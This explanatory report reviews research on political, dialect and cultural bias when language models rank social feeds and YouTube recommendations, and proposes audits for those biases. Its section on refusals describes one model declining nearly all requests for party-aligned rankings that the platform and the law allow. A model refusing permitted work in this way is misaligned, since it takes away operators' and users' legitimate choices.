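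Three language models reordered the 30 recommendations under two prompts, one specifying only a good match with the person's viewing and the other adding social constraints. The researchers also tried an embedding ranker, which can't take instructions. It turns each video's text into a vector and puts the videos closest to the person's recent viewing first.

The table shows AUCs for the right-leaning sessions. For example, the AUC for extreme videos is the probability that a random extreme video ranks above a random ordinary one. "Similar to next video" refers to the candidate most like the video the person watched next.

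| Ranking | Similar to next video | Same topic as viewing | Viewer's political side | Conspiratorial or extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Embedding ranker | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Personalization: GPT-4o-mini | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Personalization: GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Personalization: Qwen3.8 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
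| With constraints: GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| With constraints: GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| With constraints: Qwen3.8 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

When asked only to personalize, all three models ranked videos from the viewer's side higher. Two of them also ranked conspiratorial and extreme videos higher. With higher positions weighted more heavily, such videos made up 20% of the top five in YouTube's order and 35% under those two models.

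GPT-5.6 Sol is only a partial exception. It didn't promote extreme videos on average, but as with the other two models, their placement depended more on a person's past viewing than it did in YouTube's order. The average could therefore hide an increase for the people who had watched extreme videos the most.

The embedding ranker favoured the viewer's side and extreme videos about as strongly as any of the language models did. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from matching videos to a viewing history, which any content-based ranker might do. People who watch conservative videos, for example, tend to have conservative language in their histories.

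The constraints worked on all three models, though much better on the two newer ones. They also reduced relevance somewhat compared with the unconstrained prompt. Ghasemian and colleagues emphasize that the constrained rankers still matched or beat YouTube on both measures of relevance. But YouTube is easy to match on these measures, because its order is no better than chance at putting similar videos first and was presumably designed for something else. In the 106 sessions where the 30 candidates included the video the person watched next, YouTube's AUC for that video was 0.70 and the constrained ranker's was 0.59. This comparison rests on 18 people and favours YouTube, whose recommendations may have influenced what they watched, but it suggests that the constraints may reduce relevance more than the main results imply.

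The constrained prompt also asked for a range of political views. With this prompt, the model ranked videos from the viewer's own side slightly below the rest, but the top ten were not measurably more varied than YouTube's. Most of the extreme videos in the data lean right, so moving them down would by itself lower the ranking of videos from the viewer's side in these sessions.

GPT-4o-mini labeled the videos for political lean and extreme content. Its 62% precision on extreme content is an average over all videos. If the videos it wrongly labeled extreme were mostly conservative, a ranker that ranked ordinary conservative commentary low would look successful in the table.

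### When topic and party conflict

In real viewing histories, topic and party tend to go together. Someone who watches conservative videos about immigration will mostly be offered more of the same, so a ranker that promotes those videos could be matching on either topic or party. Ghasemian and colleagues separated the two with artificial sessions. Each history covered one topic (abortion, immigration or elections) from one extreme of the political spectrum. The 30 candidates included videos on the same topic from the opposite extreme and videos on the other two topics from the viewer's side. A ranker that matches on topic will therefore promote videos from the opposing side, while one that matches on party will promote videos on the other topics.

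The columns show the topic and political side of the viewing history. Each cell gives the AUC for the viewer's topic, then the AUC for the viewer's political side.

| Ranker | Abortion, left | Abortion, right | Immigration, left | Immigration, right | Elections, left | Elections, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding ranker | 1.00 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.98 / 0.33 | 0.87 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.37 | 0.88 / 0.40 |
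| GPT-4o-mini | 0.85 / 0.35 | 0.91 / 0.29 | 0.73 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.35 / 0.62 | 0.39 / 0.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.00 / 0.35 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.99 / 0.27 | 0.96 / 0.32 | 0.63 / 0.46 | 0.46 / 0.59 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.93 / 0.38 | 0.96 / 0.33 | 0.97 / 0.28 | 0.77 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.33 / 0.66 |

On abortion and immigration, every ranker put topic ahead of party, even though that meant showing people videos from the other political side. On elections, the language models mostly put party first, although the prompt didn't include it. The researchers suggest that elections are harder to recognize as a topic because videos about them also discuss the economy, abortion and immigration. But GPT-5.6 Sol still put topic first for people with left-wing histories, and Qwen3.8 hardly favoured either.

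The embedding ranker kept to the topic on elections as well, because its vectors placed election videos from the opposing side closer to the viewer's history (similarity 0.54) than videos on other topics from the viewer's own side (0.35). The language models captured enough about politics to use party as a substitute for topic, a bias that a cruder ranker lacks.

In a second test, all the candidates covered the same topic, so only their politics varied. Every ranker favoured the viewer's side. For people with strongly conservative histories, the language models' AUCs for strongly conservative videos were 0.80 to 0.89 on immigration and 0.52 to 0.78 on abortion. For people with moderately conservative histories, the rankers put strongly conservative videos above moderately conservative ones on immigration and elections, but did the reverse on abortion. A language model prompted only to find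 a good match can therefore move a moderate viewer toward more extreme material on some topics.

### Political lean in choosing posts and sources

The constrained YouTube prompt called for variety only among "legitimate and fact-based viewpoints", so the model had to classify which viewpoints qualified. Any political bias in that classification would carry over into the ranking.

In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) tested feed ranking for political bias. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash random sets of 100 posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked each model for the top ten. The six prompts ranged from "Rank these posts" to requests for popular, engaging, informative or controversial posts. The models saw only the text, with no author names or like counts. Altogether, they chose 54,000 of 540,000 posts.

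On X, left-leaning authors wrote 17.9% of the posts shown and, on average, about 27% of those chosen. Right-leaning authors' share fell from 43.4% to about 39%. They were still the larger group, although Pagan and colleagues, who report these figures, say the political make-up of the posts was inverted. The effect is nonetheless substantial, because left-leaning authors' share of the chosen posts was about one and a half times their share of the posts shown.

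The size of the gap depended on the prompt. It was largest with a prompt for controversial posts and nearly disappeared with a prompt for posts likely to be popular. A plain request to rank the posts also produced a gap, so leaving out a goal doesn't prevent bias.

The models had no information about who wrote each post, so their rankings must have favored something that left-leaning authors write more often. It could be a political opinion, a subject or a style. Pagan and colleagues used two small language models to infer the authors' politics from profiles and sample posts, but didn't verify the results, and 36.6% of the posts shown came from authors whose politics remained unknown.

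The paper's main finding, that all three models favour polarized posts, calls for more caution. The paper attributes both the polarization scores and the topic labels to one tweet classifier, and the two sets of figures are suspiciously similar. The average polarization score is 0.45 on X, 0.80 on Bluesky and 0.82 on Reddit, while news and social concerns account for 45%, 78% and 82% of posts. The models also preferred news to posts about daily life, so their apparent preference for polarized posts may largely be a preference for news.

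*Hope vs. Hate* (2025) compared how people and language models rated comments on news about LGBTQ+ people, a task related to judging hostility in a feed. Democrats and independents agreed with each other more than either group agreed with Republicans, and the models' labels were closer to those of Democrats and independents. This doesn't establish which group is right, but a reranker that used such labels to demote hostile posts would probably demote more posts that Republicans consider legitimate opinion.

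Most of the evidence on credibility comes from AI search engines, which choose sources for an answer but don't rank a social feed. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that left-leaning outlets supplied 26.3% of the news citations from Google's models and right-leaning outlets 0.8%. For OpenAI's models, the shares were 14.5% and 0.3%. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that every engine it tested cited sources that leaned left on average.

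These figures don't prove that the models judge sources by their politics. More than 89% of the outlets that each company's models cited had high quality ratings. A search engine that favored highly rated outlets, regardless of their politics, could lean left if more of those outlets were on the left. The ratings are also human judgements that many conservatives would dispute.

*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) is a somewhat closer test, because it gave the models a list of ten sources from across the political spectrum. ChatGPT and Claude mostly chose outlets like *The New York Times* and CNN over Fox News and the *New York Post*. The bias was less obvious in Gemini, but 99.4% of its citations were to sources outside the list, so the test could hardly have detected a bias.

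### Is the AAPA goal bipartisan?

Piccardi and colleagues call their intervention on X bipartisan because its effect on warmth toward the other party didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. This finding is about readers, and doesn't show whether the classifier treats left-wing and right-wing authors alike.

Suppose the model catches 90% of hostile posts by right-wing authors but only 60% of those by left-wing authors, and that people mostly read authors from their own side. If warmth rises in proportion to the hostile posts removed, Republicans might warm by 2.7 degrees and Democrats by 1.8. With twice as many Democrats as Republicans, the average is 2.1 degrees, matching the experiment's result. Both parties benefit, but hostile posts by right-wing authors are much more likely to be removed than equally hostile posts by left-wing authors.

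The experiment could not have detected a gap as small as the invented 0.9 degrees. If the reduction trial had the same party balance as the whole study, the margin of error for the difference between the parties was about four degrees either way.

The higher share of flagged posts in Republicans' feeds doesn't show bias either, because hostility may be more common there. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) found toxic content in 21.4% of right-leaning election posts, 18.9% of left-leaning ones and 4.0% of neutral ones, and the difference between left and right varied by issue. According to *F*** You Biden* (2026), Çetinkaya and colleagues found that both parties' supporters were more toxic when replying to the other side on Twitter in 2020, and that the increase was larger among Democrats. A sample of replies could therefore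 show a different gap between the parties than a sample of original posts.

A classifier's fairness to both political sides depends on how often it wrongly flags acceptable posts from each side and how often it misses hostile ones. Flagging the same share of posts from each side doesn't prove fairness. If 20% of one side's posts and 30% of the other's were hostile, a classifier that flagged 25% of each would wrongly flag some acceptable posts from the first side and miss some hostile posts from the second. Calculating these error rates requires human judgements of posts by both sides, preferably from raters in both parties.

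Even equal error rates wouldn't satisfy people who object to the rules themselves, such as the one that counts opposition to bipartisan cooperation as a fault.

### Dialect, minority speech and culture

A model that learned mostly from standard written English may misread people who write differently. It may mistake friendly teasing within a group for abuse, or a reclaimed slur for an attack. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which members of minority groups described racism on social media, sometimes repeating the abuse they had received, and platforms treated their posts as hate speech. That research concerns content moderation, where platforms often remove such posts. The same error by a reranker would be harder to notice, because the post would stay up but fewer people would see it.

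The closest evidence on dialect bias in feed ranking comes from Pagan and colleagues, who found that the models chose posts with longer words than average on all three platforms. They interpret this as a preference for technical or formal language. Such a preference could disadvantage dialect speakers and anyone else who writes informally. However, they did not compare posts that said the same thing in different varieties of English, so the finding is not a test of dialect bias.

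The same study found no bias against minority authors, but this is weak evidence because it identified only 5% of authors as belonging to a minority and couldn't classify 48.4%. People who mention their identity in their profiles may also write differently from those who don't. Gender differences were small and inconsistent across models. Women's share of the posts Claude chose was about four percentage points lower than their share of all posts, while the other two models chose slightly more posts by women than their share.

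Cultural assumptions can also bias value-based feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose Schwartz's theory partly because psychologists have tested it in many countries, but they acknowledge that language models tend to produce text with Western values. GPT-4o may miss some expressions of a value even if questionnaires based on the theory measure that value well. A young man's post about turning down a job abroad to stay near his parents might express caring or tradition to one reader and a lack of ambition to another. If GPT-4o consistently interpreted such posts as a lack of ambition, a user in a country where people commonly see them as caring could ask for more caring and see fewer of these posts.

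A ranker tested on Democrats and Republicans may not treat parties in other countries fairly. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) collected 5,280 responses from six models to test their political associations across cultures. It reported partisan bias in over 91% of each model's answers, with even higher rates for neutral, natural-sounding questions than for adversarial ones. This makes bias in feed ranking plausible but doesn't demonstrate it, because the models were writing text, and a question that invites a model to link a party with some quality is very different from a request to rate a post for tolerance.

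### Position in the prompt

When a model compares several items, their order in the prompt can affect its answer. *Fact or Fiction?* (2024) notes that language models used as judges are prone to order and length biases. That observation is about evaluating written answers, not ranking feeds, but a prompt with 30 videos or 100 posts creates many opportunities for such a bias to affect the ranking.

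If a model favours the first few posts it is given, the effect depends on how the software orders the candidates. If the software keeps the platform's order, the new ranking will keep part of the engagement-based one, and the engineers may think the written goal has little effect. If it shuffles the candidates, the model will favour random posts. Pagan and colleagues drew their 100 posts at random each time, so a preference for early posts would have made their results noisier without favouring either party.

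Scoring each post in a separate request keeps other posts from affecting its score, though the order of the questions could still matter. Piccardi and colleagues sent posts in groups of up to ten, so the other posts in a group might occasionally have changed the model's answers about a post.

Length bias is easier to overlook, because reordering the posts doesn't remove it. The YouTube study limited every summary to 150 words, and Pagan and colleagues cut posts off at 200 characters. Both limits reduce differences in length. A live feed that mixes long essays with one-line jokes could have a stronger bias than either study would reveal.

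### Refusals and model updates

A model's developer can also affect a feed by deciding what the model will refuse to do. Ghasemian and colleagues tried a third prompt, which asked for videos that matched both the topic and the political side of a person's viewing. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 590 of 600 requests, while GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 produced rankings.

Many people would approve of those refusals, but the refusals give the model's developer a say in which feeds are possible. A feed for supporters of one party might work with one company's model and fail with another's, even if the platform and the law allow it.

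A model's refusal to process a post also affects the feed, because the software still has to put the post somewhere. If it falls back on the platform's order, the reader gets the engagement-based ranking. If it counts an unanswered question as "no", as Piccardi and colleagues' software does when a request takes too long, a post that the model refuses to process can't get a high AAPA score. A model that refused to process graphic threats could then leave the worst posts where they were. If it refused more often for posts about one party, the written goal would apply mainly to posts about the other.

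Hidden restrictions are harder to detect than open refusals. Ghasemian and colleagues suspect that the same safeguards kept GPT-5.6 Sol from promoting extreme videos under the ordinary personalization prompt, though they can't confirm it. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 did promote such videos under that prompt. Neither the developer nor the model's age explains the difference, since GPT-4o-mini also comes from OpenAI and Qwen3.8 belongs to the same generation as Sol.

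A platform therefore can't predict a new model's effect from its reputation. Suppose a video service uses the constrained prompt with GPT-4o-mini and then switches to Sol. The probability that an extreme video ranks above an ordinary one drops from 43% to 24%. The service might welcome this, but creators of borderline videos could lose much of their audience overnight, and the published instructions would show no change.

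Closed models can also change when their developers update them, which Pagan and colleagues list as a limitation of their results. An operator can keep using the same version of a downloadable model like Qwen3.8 indefinitely. This makes the ranking more predictable, but it also preserves the model's biases.

### Audits that could find these biases

Because an overall accuracy score can hide all of these biases, each one needs its own test.

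| Possible bias | Test | Evidence of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring the reader's side | Rerank candidates on one topic that differ only in their politics | The reader's side ranks higher without an instruction to promote it |
| Judging parties differently | Swap the party names in otherwise identical posts | The score changes with the name |
| Unequal errors | Have people from both parties rate posts by each side | The model wrongly flags or misses more posts from one side |
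| Trusting sources by name | Show the same article under different outlets' names | The score changes with the outlet |
| Dialect | Have fluent speakers write the same post in two dialects | One version consistently scores worse |
| Cultural assumptions | Collect ratings in several countries | The model's errors are larger in some countries |
| Position | Shuffle the same candidates and rank them repeatedly | Items rank higher when they appear in certain places |
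| Refusals and updates | Rerun a fixed set of posts on every new version | Refusals or changes in rank are concentrated on one topic or side |

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) is a good model for the party-name test. In it, every language model labels each of 200 political statements five times, once with no party name and once with each of four Austrian parties' names. Since the statements stay the same, any consistent difference must come from the party's name. The design adapts an experiment in which human coders rated statements more favourably when the Greens' name was attached and less favourably when the far-right FPÖ's was. Human ratings are therefore a neutral standard only if the raters judge posts without seeing the party.

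Swapping party names to test for bias works badly for some posts. "Republicans want to restrict abortion" is an ordinary political claim, but replacing "Republicans" with "Democrats" makes it false, and a model could reasonably score it differently. The test also misses indirect bias. Pagan and colleagues did not give their models authors' names or parties, yet the models still chose more posts by left-leaning authors. To find such bias, an auditor has to compare each side's share of the top posts with its share of the candidate posts, preferably among posts on the same subject.

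*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tests trust in sources by having a model rank pairs of news outlets by their journalistic standards while varying how the outlets are identified, for instance by account handle, follower count or year of founding. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compares models' ratings of 2,302 news outlets with those of two rating agencies. An auditor could combine these approaches to check whether a model scores the same article differently depending on its opinion of the outlet named as the source.

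Comparing error rates is the most expensive test. If a model wrongly flags 6% of acceptable posts by one side and 9% by the other, an auditor would need about 1,200 acceptable posts from each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five raters per post, that is 12,000 ratings for one language and one goal. The auditor should also report errors separately against Democrats' and Republicans' ratings, since a model's decisions can match the average rating while consistently being closer to one group's.

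Most of the other tests are easy to run because the model can rate invented posts without anyone seeing them. But the tests need to run on the live system. Any published record of changes to the written goal should also list every change of model.

### Compared with the biases of engagement-based ranking

Engagement-based ranking also has political effects. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithmic feed moved people's opinions in a conservative direction, while the language models in Pagan and colleagues' study favoured left-leaning authors. The two biases can't be compared directly, because one is a change in readers' opinions and the other is a difference in which posts a model selects. There is also no reason to expect them to cancel out if a platform combines both kinds of ranking.

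The YouTube study compares YouTube's ranker with three language models on the same videos. When told only to personalize, the models favoured the viewer's side more than YouTube did, and two of them promoted more extreme material. When given explicit constraints, all three promoted extreme material less than YouTube did.

YouTube is an imperfect stand-in for engagement-based ranking, because its full objectives are secret and it may already demote extreme videos. An AUC of 0.50 shows that YouTube's order didn't favour the viewer's side within the list of 30 candidates, but YouTube also selected those candidates, so the list itself could have been one-sided. Ghasemian and colleagues describe earlier research on YouTube's political effects as mixed. Some audits found no path toward extremism and only mild ideological narrowing, and researchers still dispute whether the recommendations lean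 left or right.

Language models can also reproduce the faults of engagement-based ranking. When Pagan and colleagues asked for the posts most likely to attract likes, shares and comments, Claude and Gemini chose more toxic posts than average. When they asked for informative posts, all three models chose fewer toxic posts. The toxicity of the selection thus depended strongly on the prompt. The preference for left-leaning authors varied less, and the researchers doubt that better wording alone would remove it.

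Biases in language models could also affect more platforms than biases in click-trained rankers. A click-trained ranker learns from one platform's users, so its biases will differ from those of a ranker trained elsewhere. If many platforms and custom feeds use the same few language models, an author whose posts one model misinterprets could lose readers on every feed that uses it.

Outsiders can test a language model more easily than a click-trained ranker, because they can give it invented posts. A click-trained ranker also needs a reader's history and often relies on people's reactions to a post, which an invented post doesn't have. To test one, researchers usually have to recruit users or imitate them with automated accounts, as the YouTube study's data required, and even then they may not learn why a post moved.
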